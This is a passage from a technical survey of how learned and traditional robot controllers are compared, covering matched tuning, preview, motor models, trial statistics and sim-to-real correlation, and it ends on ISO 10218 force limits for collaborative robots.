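*Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) examines earlier studies of drones that follow a moving target. These studies usually compare the learned controller with a traditional one called a geometric controller, which has two nested loops. The outer loop compares the drone's position and velocity with their targets and computes the acceleration the drone needs. The inner loop tilts the drone so that its thrust produces that acceleration. Each loop multiplies its errors by fixed numbers called gains.

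For each controller, Kunapuli and colleagues checked whether researchers had optimised it for a stated objective, whether they had done so on moving paths, and whether it could use information about the path ahead. According to the survey's table, four studies had both a learned and a geometric controller, and in all four the researchers optimised only the learned one for an objective. One of the four, the study of a controller called DATT, was also unequal in the other two respects. In the other three, the researchers optimised neither controller on moving paths, and neither could use information about the path ahead.

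To remove all three differences, Kunapuli and colleagues scored both controllers with the same reward,

$$r=15\,e^{-\|p-p_d\|/\delta}-4\,|\psi-\psi_d|-0.05\,\|v-v_d\|-0.01\,\|\omega-\omega_d\|,$$

where $p$ is position, $\psi$ the direction the drone faces (its yaw), $v$ velocity and $\omega$ angular velocity, and the subscript $d$ marks the target. The highest possible reward is 15. The tolerance $\delta$ shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1 metres as the network trains, so training first rewards getting close to the target and later rewards precision.

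PPO adjusted the 275,717 weights of a neural network over 200 million simulated steps, which took about half an hour. An automatic search adjusted eight gains of the geometric controller to maximise the same reward on the same kind of path. Both controllers received the next ten points of the path. The network used them directly, while the geometric controller used them to estimate the target's acceleration and how that acceleration was changing.

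The researchers then took away one advantage at a time. The table gives the position error of a drone with a rigid arm, whose task was to keep the end of the arm on a moving target. The error is the root mean square over a run, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Setup | Learned | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| matched | 0.117 m | 0.136 m |
| gains set by hand | not applicable | 0.167 m |
| optimised for hovering only | 0.172 m | 0.153 m |
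| no view of the path ahead | 0.406 m | 0.318 m |

The view ahead matters most. If only the learned controller had it, the geometric controller's error would appear almost three times as large as the learned controller's. When both have it, the geometric controller's error is about 16% larger. Some earlier studies replaced the missing information with an integral term, which corrects errors that persist over time. In this test, the integral term made the geometric controller slightly worse, with an error of 0.350 metres.

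*RAPTOR* (2025), which describes a single network that can fly 12 different quadrotors, gives a similar explanation for the limits of a learned controller. It suggests that the main obstacle to more agile tracking is that the network has no information about the path ahead.

Tuning by hand has a smaller effect, but it is enough to change which controller scores higher. The learned controller earned an average reward of 13.62 on this robot. The geometric controller earned 13.49 with gains set by hand and 13.79 with optimised gains. Researchers who skipped the optimisation would have reported that the learned controller was better.

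### Matched results over 1,000 trials

The main comparison covers a plain quadrotor as well as the one with the arm. Each target moved along a smooth looping path made of sine waves. The table gives averages over 1,000 trials:

| Robot | Controller | Reward | Position error | Yaw error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quadrotor | learned | 14.20 | 0.119 m | 0.274 rad |
| quadrotor | geometric | 13.45 | 0.158 m | 0.483 rad |
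| quadrotor with arm | learned | 13.62 | 0.118 m | 0.487 rad |
| quadrotor with arm | geometric | 13.79 | 0.136 m | 0.405 rad |

Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that the geometric controller does better on reward. That is true for the robot with the arm, but on the plain quadrotor the learned controller does better on all three measures. The geometric controller's position error also varies more on the quadrotor, with a standard deviation of 0.20 metres, which is larger than its average error, compared with 0.05 metres for the learned controller.

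The averages don't show how the error changes during a run. Each run begins with the drone away from its target and often facing the wrong way. The learned controller corrects this faster but then keeps a small constant error, while the geometric controller takes longer to bring its typical error to zero.

The length of a test can determine which of two controllers has the lower average error. Suppose controller A is half a metre off target for 0.5 seconds and 3 centimetres off from then on, while controller B is half a metre off for 0.6 seconds and then exactly on target. Over 10 seconds, A has the lower root-mean-square error, at 11.6 centimetres against 12.2 for B. Over 60 seconds, B has the lower error, at 5.0 centimetres against 5.5 for A. A drone that films a building for ten minutes needs B, but one that dodges obstacles may need A.

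### Catching a ball

To test fast reactions, Kunapuli and colleagues had the drone with the arm catch simulated balls. They used controllers optimised for reaching a fixed point and holding position there. The geometric controller works from the drone's centre of mass, not from the end of the arm that has to make the catch. To check whether this was a handicap, they trained one network that observed the end of the arm and another that observed only the centre of mass. The table gives the share of balls caught, depending on how long the drone had to reach the ball:

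| Controller | 0.79 s | 1.09 s | 1.53 s | 1.99 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| learned, observes end of arm | 65% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| learned, observes centre of mass | 72% | 75% | 85% | 94% |
| geometric | 30% | 37% | 49% | 97% |

With two seconds available, all three controllers caught nearly every ball. With less time, the learned controllers caught far more than the geometric one, although the network that observed the end of the arm was not the best at the shortest time. The other network received the same observations as the geometric controller and still caught about twice as many balls at 0.79 and 1.09 seconds, so observations cannot explain most of the gap. Kunapuli and colleagues suspect the cause is the geometric controller's nested structure, in which the drone must first work out a tilt and then turn to it.

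This is the clearest advantage for learning in the study, and an average tracking error would not have shown it. Testing the same drone on a slow path would give no reason to prefer the network.

### Wrong masses and slow motors

In the trials so far, both controllers had an accurate description of the robot. Kunapuli and colleagues next randomly varied the quadrotor's mass, resistance to turning and thrust-to-weight ratio by up to 20%. They optimised versions of each controller with no variation, 20% variation and 40% variation.

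| Variation during optimisation | Learned: reward, position error | Geometric: reward, position error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 13.35, 0.124 m | 12.01, 0.163 m |
| 20% | 13.56, 0.119 m | 12.16, 0.161 m |
| 40% | 13.51, 0.113 m | 11.83, 0.216 m |

Even the network that had never been trained on varied drones scored higher than every version of the geometric controller. In safe-control-gym, by contrast, the model-based controllers coped better with a wrong pole length. These results need not conflict, because the tests changed different properties of different robots, and a geometric controller is particularly sensitive to a wrong mass. It computes thrust from the nominal mass, so a drone that is 20% too heavy sinks until the position error produces enough extra thrust. With a position gain of 10 per second squared, it would settle about 20 centimetres too low. Better gains can shrink this offset,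 but removing it requires a correction for persistent errors or an updated estimate of the mass. Neither study shows that one family of controllers is generally more robust to a wrong model.

The last test added motors that take time to change speed and cannot exceed a maximum thrust. One version of each controller had been optimised with these effects and one without:

| Controller | Optimised with | Reward | Position error |
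|---|---|---|---|
| learned | simple dynamics | 2.94 | 0.856 m |
| learned | realistic motors | 13.05 | 0.164 m |
| geometric | simple dynamics | 12.71 | 0.234 m |
| geometric | realistic motors | 12.60 | 0.183 m |

The network trained on simple dynamics failed almost completely. Kunapuli and colleagues think it had learned to switch the thrust abruptly between extremes, which works only if the motors respond instantly. The geometric controller's performance dropped little because its fixed structure prevents it from exploiting the simulator's errors. When the network was trained on realistic dynamics, it did slightly better than the geometric controller. Either controller can therefore win, depending on whether the learned one was trained with the motor behaviour used in the test.

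All of this took place in simulation, where conditions are easiest to keep equal. The researchers leave hardware tests and other kinds of robot to future work.

### Drone racing and the choice of objective

An earlier comparison tried to find out why learned controllers had become so good at racing. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared a controller trained by reinforcement learning with two forms of MPC. The first, trajectory tracking, follows a time-optimal flight plan that takes hours to compute beforehand. The second, contouring control, follows a path but chooses its own speed along it. The learned controller had no path to follow. It earned a reward for getting closer to the next gate:

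$$r_k=\|g_k-p_{k-1}\|-\|g_k-p_k\|-0.01\,\|\omega_k\|,$$

where $g_k$ is the centre of the gate, $p_k$ the drone's position and $\omega_k$ its angular velocity. There was also a penalty of 10 for a collision and a bonus of 10 for finishing.

All three methods used the same simple model of the drone, either for planning or for training. The table gives average lap times and the share of successful runs:

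| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| simulator with the simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| more realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking failed partly because of its settings. A time-optimal plan uses all the available thrust, which leaves none to correct mistakes. In earlier flights with a lower thrust limit, the same approach had succeeded every time, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. A racing team would probably prefer 5.35 seconds and an 85% success rate, but the owner of an expensive drone might accept 6.12 seconds to avoid crashes. Contouring control also needed expert tuning at the track, whereas the learned controller went from simulation to the real drone without further tuning.

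Song and colleagues then tested the effects of the method and the objective separately. They trained a network on the tracking objective that MPC uses. MPC followed the plan more closely than the network in both simulators, so reinforcement learning was not the better optimiser. They then trained two networks without domain randomisation, one to follow the plan and one to make progress through the gates. In the realistic simulator, the network trained to follow the plan failed, while the one trained to make progress passed every gate. They concluded that reinforcement learning won because it could use a better objective. These experiments are stronger evidence than the lap times because each changes only one thing.

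They attributed MPC's disadvantage to the fact that classic optimal control methods cannot optimise progress through gates, an objective that is not smooth. Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, used a controller that needs no derivatives, so it can pursue the same kind of objective as the learned controller. At every step, it simulates thousands of random command sequences and averages them, giving the best ones the most weight. In simulation, its times for three laps on each of three tracks were within about 2% to 4% of those of a precomputed optimal plan. On a real drone it took 6.56 seconds, compared with a theoretical best of 6.33.

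A conventional contouring controller was faster on the real drone, at 5.84 seconds, but passed the gates less accurately. Zhao and colleagues did not race a learned controller, so their results do not show whether a model-based controller with this objective would match a learned one. They do show that planning with a model need not share a limitation of one kind of MPC solver.

*Race to Recovery* (2026), a review of work on racing and drifting, describes reinforcement learning as the strongest demonstrated approach for vehicles at the limit of their grip. The results of Song and colleagues support this for speed, but they do not show that reinforcement learning would still outperform traditional control if both had the same objective.

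### A drone that turns into a car

In *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition*, Mandralis, Murray and Gharib (2025) compared learned and traditional controllers on a robot that is hard to model. Their 5.5-kilogram drone, ATMO, folds its propellers outward in mid-air and lands on wheels. Once the propellers tilt by more than 60 degrees, full thrust can no longer hold the drone up, so the controller has to complete the landing as the drone falls.

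Both controllers landed the real robot. In the two representative landings the researchers report, the learned controller touched down at 0.5 metres per second and MPC at 1.0. The learned controller wobbled more from side to side, while MPC drifted in yaw. The learned controller worked on the real robot only after the researchers added slow motors and a 20-millisecond sensor delay to its training. MPC worked without accounting for either, much like the geometric controller in Kunapuli and colleagues' motor test.

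The team then simulated 64 pushes of different strengths and directions for each controller. The learned controller landed gently and close to its goal until the push reached about 1.25 to 1.5 times the robot's maximum thrust, and then failed. MPC was less accurate after weak pushes and often hit the ground too hard, but it recovered from some of the strongest pushes.

In the final test, three of the four propellers lost 10% to 20% of their thrust and the fourth gained 10%. The learned controller still recovered from considerable pushes, while MPC failed in almost every case. The learned controller's training had not included this combination, but it had included random pushes and thrust up to 20% too high or too low on all four propellers together. MPC had no information about changes in thrust. The simulator also included motor lag and sensor delay, which the learned controller had trained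 with and MPC did not account for.

The objectives differed too. Training penalised the learned controller for hard contact with the ground, and impact speed was one of the test's two measures, whereas MPC followed a descending path. Mandralis and colleagues acknowledge that the two controllers were built with different information, and propose testing a version of MPC that accounts for motor lag and delay. They also note that MPC could adapt to weak propellers if another program estimated the fault. For now, their results compare a learned controller built with more information to an MPC controller built with less, so they are useful for choosing between these two programs but are weak evidence about the two methods.

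### Tuning effort and computing time

Tuning can change how traditional controllers rank, even in a comparison with no learned controller. Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026) tested four of them on a simulated quadrotor in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*. One was a PID controller, which reacts to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Another was a sliding-mode controller, which applies a strong, steady correction whenever a combination of position and speed errors leaves a narrow band. Each controller flew 50 runs with its original settings and 50 with the best of 12 candidate settings.

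| Controller | Position error, original settings | Position error, best of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| LQR | 0.300 m | 0.238 m |
| PID | 0.372 m | 0.226 m |
| MPC | 0.396 m | 0.377 m |
| sliding mode | 1.105 m | 0.115 m |

Sliding mode went from last place to first. The new ranking held in 50 fresh runs, and it held when each controller had 48 candidates. But the researchers had let one of the sliding-mode gains vary over a wider range than the other settings. When every setting had the same relative range, sliding mode's error in the fresh runs was 0.228 metres, about the same as PID's. Giving every method the same number of attempts is therefore not enough to make tuning equal, because researchers still choose how far each setting may vary.

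MPC did badly in the first test partly because it had no information about the path ahead. The ability to use that information is one of the main reasons to choose MPC. In the new runs, providing it reduced MPC's error from 0.370 to 0.268 metres.

MPC also has to finish each calculation before the next command is due, here within 20 milliseconds. Dao and colleagues measured how long each calculation took, then repeated the simulations with those delays. Whenever a command was late, the drone kept using the previous one. Three of the four MPC versions lost control with the delays measured on a desktop computer, and all four did with those from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer that a drone could carry. These failures would not have appeared in a simulator that pauses until MPC has finished. When the solver was limited to 100 steps per calculation, it missed no deadlines.

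Computing power also affected the racing controller of Zhao and colleagues. Each command took 0.4 milliseconds to compute on a desktop graphics card and 6.7 on the drone's own computer. To keep up in flight, they cut the number of simulated command sequences from 8,192 to 2,048. In simulation with the full number, their sampling method had followed the path better than a conventional solver on two of three tracks. On the real drone, it did worse than the solver, with an error of 0.46 metres compared with 0.36.

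### What has to be equal

Together, these studies suggest six things that a comparison has to match, or at least report.

| What to match | How to match it |
|---|---|
| prior model | base the MPC model and the training simulator on the same measurements, including motor lag and delays |
| data | count all real and simulated experience, including the data used to build the model |
| tuning effort | allow the same number of attempts, over ranges of similar width |
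| sensing | give both the same measurements, noise and view of the path ahead |
| computing time | use the same onboard computer and treat late commands as late |
| objective | optimise both for the quantity that the test measures |

A fair comparison also requires the same test for both kinds of controller. *NanoBench* (2026), a benchmark for very small quadrotors, tests its traditional controllers in real flight and its learned ones in a simulator built from flight data. It states that the two sets of results cannot be compared directly.

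Some of these conditions are hard to meet exactly. The same number of attempts is not equivalent for tuning eight gains and training 275,717 network weights. A network can learn from millions of simulated flights, while a geometric controller may stop improving after a few hundred.

Whether model predictive control (MPC) or reinforcement learning performs better seems to depend partly on the quality of the system model. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 studies that compare the two methods. About half concern robots or vehicles, and the rest cover systems such as heating, power and traffic. Five include real-world experiments. When the model was known, most of the studies favoured MPC, usually by a small amount. Its objective value was better by less than 4% in two of them and by 16% in a third. Reinforcement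 learning appeared better in some studies with poor models, but those studies did not include robust control, so their traditional controllers were not designed to handle a poor model.

### When equal access is the wrong test

Comparing methods with equal access to resources shows which one uses them better, but someone choosing a controller usually wants to know which will work best with the resources at hand. A company with an accurate simulator and a weak onboard computer has good reason to choose a learned controller because, as Lee explains, reinforcement learning moves much of the computation from flight to training. Forcing both methods to use the same total amount of computation would remove an advantage that the company would have in practice. Similarly, a team with a good set of equations and ten minutes of flight data should not ignore the equations just because PPO cannot use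 them.

Giving both controllers the same sensors can also hide a strength of learned ones. Reiter and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can work with almost any input, including camera images, while MPC usually needs an estimate of the physical state. But most of the comparisons they review gave both methods the same state. This is fair to MPC but leaves out the cases where a learned controller may be most useful.

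PPO cannot use equations directly, and a gradient-based MPC solver cannot optimise a discontinuous reward. A practical comparison should count these limits because they belong to the methods themselves. But an engineer could tune a geometric controller that still has its factory settings, or account for a known motor delay in an MPC controller, before the test. Without such corrections, a poor score reflects the preparation more than the method.

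When methods can use different amounts of a resource, comparing them across a range of budgets is more informative than comparing them at one. Yuan and colleagues plotted tracking error against seconds of training data. Their curves show that GP-MPC is the better choice for the cart-pole when no data is available, but that PPO and SAC perform about as well once they have enough data, which a fast simulator can supply. Researchers could make similar plots for tuning attempts or onboard computing time, ending each method's curve where more of the resource no longer helps.

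## What trials, training runs and simulations can show

Even when a comparison matches models, data and tuning, the worse controller can come first by chance. Another set of episodes might go differently, another training run would produce a different controller, and a real robot may not behave like the simulated one. Collecting more of one kind of data does not remove the other uncertainties. A million simulated episodes with one trained controller cannot show how the next training run will turn out or how the controller will perform on a real floor.

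### A hundred runs without a failure

Suppose a robot completes $n$ runs without a collision. If every run has the same probability $p$ of a collision and the runs are independent, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p_{\max})^n=0.05,\qquad p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

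| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

After 100 clean runs, the true collision rate could therefore still be as high as one in 34. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000, a robot needs 2,995 clean runs, which take about 50 hours at one minute each. If the test plan allows one collision, it needs about 4,740 runs to support the same claim.

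The formula assumes that the runs are independent and representative of the conditions in which the robot will work. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) state the same assumption for their statistical test in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) show how easily this assumption can fail in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*. Their shirt-folding controller succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting conditions. After the lab was reorganised, they ran it twice more from each condition, and it failed all eight times. If its success rate had still been 65%, the probability of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400.

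Repeating runs from the same starting condition also adds less information than testing new ones. Before the reorganisation, the shirt-folding controller succeeded in all 15 runs from three starting conditions but in only 3 of 10 runs from two others. If a robot does ten runs from each of ten starting conditions and the outcome depends only on the start, 100 runs without a failure give no more information than ten. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 26% instead of 3%.

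Scores per trigger, such as those of Huang and colleagues, have a similar problem. A hundred clean runs with ten grasps each contain 1,000 clean grasps, which would give an upper limit of 0.3% dropped objects per grasp if the grasps were independent. But grasps within one run often share an object and lighting, so this limit is too low.

### Searching for rare failures in simulation

A simulator can find rare failures with fewer runs if it creates dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality. Importance sampling then corrects for the exaggeration by giving each failure a weight:

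$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)},$$

where $P(x_i)$ is the probability of the conditions $x_i$ in real use and $Q(x_i)$ their probability in the simulated test.

Suppose 1% of floors are wet, and a delivery robot collides on 10% of its runs across wet floors and never on dry ones. The true collision rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary simulated runs would contain one collision on average. If half the simulated floors are wet, 1,000 runs contain about 50 collisions. Weighting each collision by $0.01/0.5=0.02$ gives the correct rate of 0.1%, with a standard error of about 14% of that value. Ordinary simulation would need about 53,000 runs to be as precise.

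The estimate is accurate only if the assumed probabilities are. If 3% of real floors are wet, the estimate is a third of the true rate. If the robot also collides in the dark but the simulator models only lit conditions, the estimate omits those collisions. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that self-driving researchers have used importance sampling to support safety claims with statistical confidence. They add that the real distribution of conditions is hard to model, which can bias the guarantee.

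Another technique, splitting, copies simulated runs that come close to failure and continues each copy with new random noise. Suppose one run in ten comes within a metre of an obstacle, one in ten of those comes within 20 centimetres, and one in ten of those hits it. The collision rate is then one in 1,000, and a few hundred runs at each stage can estimate it. Splitting helps little with sudden failures, such as a sensor fault, because there is no near miss to copy.

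Looking for failures is easier than estimating their rate. The Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) used a video-generating model as the simulator in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The team edited images of a robot's workspace to add hazards, generated video of what the controller would do there, and looked for unsafe behaviour. It then reproduced some of the cases on a real robot. Such a search can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen, and a search that finds no failures may have missed the situations where they occur.

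### How many trials a comparison takes

When researchers compare controllers on real robots, they often run only 10 to 60 trials of each. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give an example in which two robot arms flip a pancake and put it on a plate. One controller succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and another in 11 of 17. Assuming beforehand that all success rates were equally likely, they estimate an 11% probability that the second controller has the higher true success rate. Ten times as many runs with the same percentages would leave almost no doubt that the first was better, so they ask researchers to report counts as well as percentages.

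If a researcher adds trials after an unclear result and repeats an ordinary statistical test, the chance of a false alarm rises above the test's nominal 5%. That rate applies only to a single test after a number of trials fixed in advance. Sequential tests account for repeated testing. In STEP, the sequential test that Snyder and colleagues propose, researchers first choose a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false-alarm rate. STEP divides that rate among the points where the test could stop and computes which success counts justify stopping at each.

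In a towel-folding task, one controller succeeded in 56% of 50 real trials and another in 92%. With the sequential test STEP, researchers could have reached a conclusion after 19 to 23 trials per controller, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. In another task, two models succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, and none of the sequential tests detected a difference. If those were the true success rates, researchers would have to allow for about 500 trials per model.

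Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend sequential testing to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of subtasks completed. Their test, N-SCORE, keeps a running measure of evidence $X$ that starts at 1. If the old controller scores $r_0$ and the new one $r_1$ in trial $n$, then

$$X_n=X_{n-1}\left(1+\xi_n\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\right),$$

where $\xi_n$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the test sets before the trial. If the new controller is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Researchers can therefore stop as soon as it does. With $\xi=0.5$, each trial in which only the new controller succeeds multiplies $X$ by 1.5, so eight such trials in a row are enough.

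Using partial scores saves trials. On five real tasks with a limit of 50 trials per controller, a full set would have taken 500 trials. STEP, which uses only success or failure, needed 376, and N-SCORE, which uses partial scores, needed 286.

Statistical tests cannot make up for badly run trials. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that researchers write detailed success criteria beforehand and have someone else score the runs. When three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down, two counted the run as a failure and one as a success. They also recommend matching starting conditions with image overlays, alternating between controllers within a session, and not telling the evaluator which controller is running.

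They also recommend describing how runs failed. In one of their tests, two controllers put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. When one controller failed, it usually had not grasped the bar or had dropped it. The other always picked up the bar but sometimes missed the tray. If the object were a glass or a knife, this difference would matter more than the success rates.

### Another training run, another controller

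Testing one trained controller more often gives no information about the next one that the same method would produce. Suppose researchers train $m$ controllers and test each for $n$ episodes. The variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{mn},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the spread between controllers and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ the spread between episodes of one controller. If these are 10 and 20 points, three controllers tested for 128 episodes each give a standard error of 5.9 points. Ten times as many episodes reduce it only to 5.8, while training ten controllers instead of three reduces it to 3.2.

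Tomilin and colleagues measured this uncertainty on CRAX by training each method with 20 seeds on all eight tasks at the easiest level. On average across methods, tasks, and both reward and safety cost, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. At 40%, an average reward of 50 would have an interval from 30 to 70, wide enough to hide most of the differences between methods.

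Beyond five seeds, the interval narrowed slowly. On the hardest tasks it was about 30% at ten seeds, according to the paper's appendix, and still about 30% at twenty, because some training runs never produced a useful controller. A narrow interval can also occur by chance. On Reach and Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty because the first three runs happened to agree.

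This spread matters to a company that retrains a controller for every new robot, but a company that installs one trained controller needs to know only how that one performs. If it trains ten and picks the one with the best test record, it has to test the winner again, because even if all ten fail in 14% of runs, there is a 40% chance that at least one completes 20 trials without a failure.

### One setting, a different winner

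Tomilin and colleagues also varied the training settings one at a time on three tasks. On Push, lowering PPO's clip setting, which limits the size of each update, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81. FOCOPS, which does not use this setting, had ranked first on Push in the main comparison. In these tests its reward was about 50, and it rose only to 71 with more training and adjustments to its own settings.

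These results come from three seeds per setting, on a task where three seeds had understated the variation. But all three methods improved by similar amounts, and a clip setting of 0.2 gave rewards in between, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Safety changed much less. Average costs at the new setting were between 24.9 and 25.9, and only PPO-Lagrangian was within the budget of 25. The main comparison used default settings that the developers of another simulator had tuned for walking without constraints, so its rankings partly reflect how well those defaults suit each method.

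A traditional controller such as an LQR has no random seeds, so the same model and weights always give the same controller. But a designer might choose different weights next time, and new measurements would give a slightly different model. In the tests by Dao and colleagues, tuning alone moved a sliding-mode controller from last place to first. To measure a spread comparable to the one across training seeds, researchers would have to repeat the whole design process several times, with new measurements and a new search for good settings. Comparing ten trained networks with one hand-tuned MPC controller shows how much the networks vary but not how much the MPC design could.

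### Whether a simulator ranks controllers correctly

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how well simulated scores predict real ones. They mostly test models that use camera images to move objects on a table. A common measure is the correlation between simulated and real success rates, but a high correlation does not mean that the rates match. If three controllers succeed in 20%, 30% and 40% of simulated runs and in 40%, 60% and 80% of real ones, the correlation is a perfect 1.

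Another measure, the mean maximum rank violation, gives more weight to ranking mistakes that would be costly. For $n$ controllers with real success rates $R_i$, it is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{j}\ |R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{simulation orders } i \text{ and } j \text{ wrongly}].$$

It is zero if the simulator ranks every pair of controllers correctly, and small if it misranks only pairs that perform about equally well.

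*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot arm, using five models, nine tasks, 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and real results under four kinds of change:

| Change | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighting and image quality | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
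| layout of objects | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| wording of the instruction | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| unfamiliar objects | 0.50 | not tested | 0.70 |
| average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena predicted the real ranking perfectly for changes of wording but not at all for changes of lighting and image quality. Layout changes did the most harm in VLA-Arena, whereas unfamiliar objects did the most harm on the real robot, so a designer who relied on it would work on the wrong weakness. REALM was the best of the three, and its average correlation rose to 0.88 after the researchers briefly trained the models on data from the simulator.

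With only five models, individual correlations are weak evidence. Two unrelated rankings of five items have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The rankings from real runs are also uncertain, because the study used only five runs for each combination of model, task and type of change.

Simulators often rank robot controllers correctly but misestimate their success rates. The Gemini Robotics Team's video model ranked eight versions of a robot model accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. The simulator in *DREAM* (2026) also ranked the models correctly but underestimated success by 7 to 14 percentage points, with one exception. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a smaller average error of 2.41 points. That is accurate enough for many choices between models, but it is 24 times a failure rate of one in 1,000.

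Some simulator validations are weaker than they appear from their headline figures. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulator against reality on a single task with three models. Two succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 across three tasks. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task because four methods per task are too few for a stable ranking.

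Pooling tasks can produce a high correlation between simulated and real success rates even if the simulator ranks the methods wrongly. Suppose two methods succeed in 90% and 85% of real runs on an easy task and in 20% and 15% on a hard one. If their simulated rates are 80% and 88% on the easy task and 10% and 18% on the hard one, the pooled correlation is 0.98, although the simulator ranks the worse method first on both tasks. *H2RBench* therefore also reports rank violations within each task.

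These results may not carry over to controllers that balance, walk or fly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, reports successful transfer from simulation in walking and drone racing, but also that contact, deformation and variation in materials remain hard to simulate. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), a reinforcement learning agent trained in simulation failed almost completely on the real system, scoring below 0.03 on a normalised scale.

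A simulation that accurately predicts a robot's success may still predict its safety poorly. In tests on a humanoid by Muraccioli and colleagues, safety filters removed every limit violation in simulation but left about one per second on the real robot.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Badithela and colleagues combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. In the simplest version of their method, researchers run the same $n$ situations on the robot and in the simulator, then $N$ more in the simulator alone. If $Y_i$ is a real score and $f_i$ a simulated one, the estimate of real performance is

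$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac1N\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N}f_j.$$

Suppose that in 50 paired runs the controller succeeds 60% of the time in reality and 70% in simulation, and that it succeeds in 72% of 2,000 further simulated runs. The simulator overstates the success rate by 10 points on the paired runs, so the estimated real success rate is 72% minus 10 points, or 62%. This corrects the simulator's average error as long as the paired situations are a random sample of those the robot will face. In tests with a robot arm, the method reduced the number of real trials needed for similar precision by 20% to 25%.

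The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts individual runs. If real and simulated scores have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a run-by-run correlation of $\rho$, each difference $Y_i-f_i$ has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which is smaller than $\sigma^2$ only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. A simulator can rank controllers well and still have a correlation below 0.5, and this simple estimate is then less precise than one from the real trials alone.

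Even if simulation and reality agree in all 50 paired runs, they could still disagree in up to 5.8% of situations, by the zero-failure formula. Any of those disagreements could be a real collision that does not occur in simulation, so with only 50 real trials, no number of extra simulated runs can show that the collision rate is as low as one in 1,000.

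## What a shared definition would have to specify

Makers of industrial robots already share definitions of safety. Their standards limit how hard a machine may press on a worker's hand and how often a protective function may fail, and a laboratory can check both without knowing the controller's design. Researchers who compare learned and traditional controllers have no equivalent definitions. The industrial definitions leave out most of what a controller does, but they are a useful model of how much detail a definition needs for two people applying it to get the same answer.

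### Injury limits for industrial robots

The main standard is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization, which published new editions of both parts in February 2025. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot alone. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the application, which also includes the workpieces, task program and supporting machinery. Both parts apply only to workplaces that exclude the public. Part 1 no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because engineers can validate only an application as collaborative. For example, an arm that may be harmless when stacking foam blocks is dangerous when it holds a knife.

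Where people and robots work without a fence between them, one way to protect people is to limit the force of any contact. ISO published limits for this in 2016 in a specification called ISO/TS 15066, and moved most of its requirements into Part 2 in 2025. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the values for 29 points on the body. They include:

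| Body region | Force when clamped | Force in a brief impact | Peak pressure when clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| face | 65 N | none given | 110 N/cm² |
| skull and forehead | 130 N | none given | 110–130 N/cm² |
| abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |
| chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
| thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 220–250 N/cm² |

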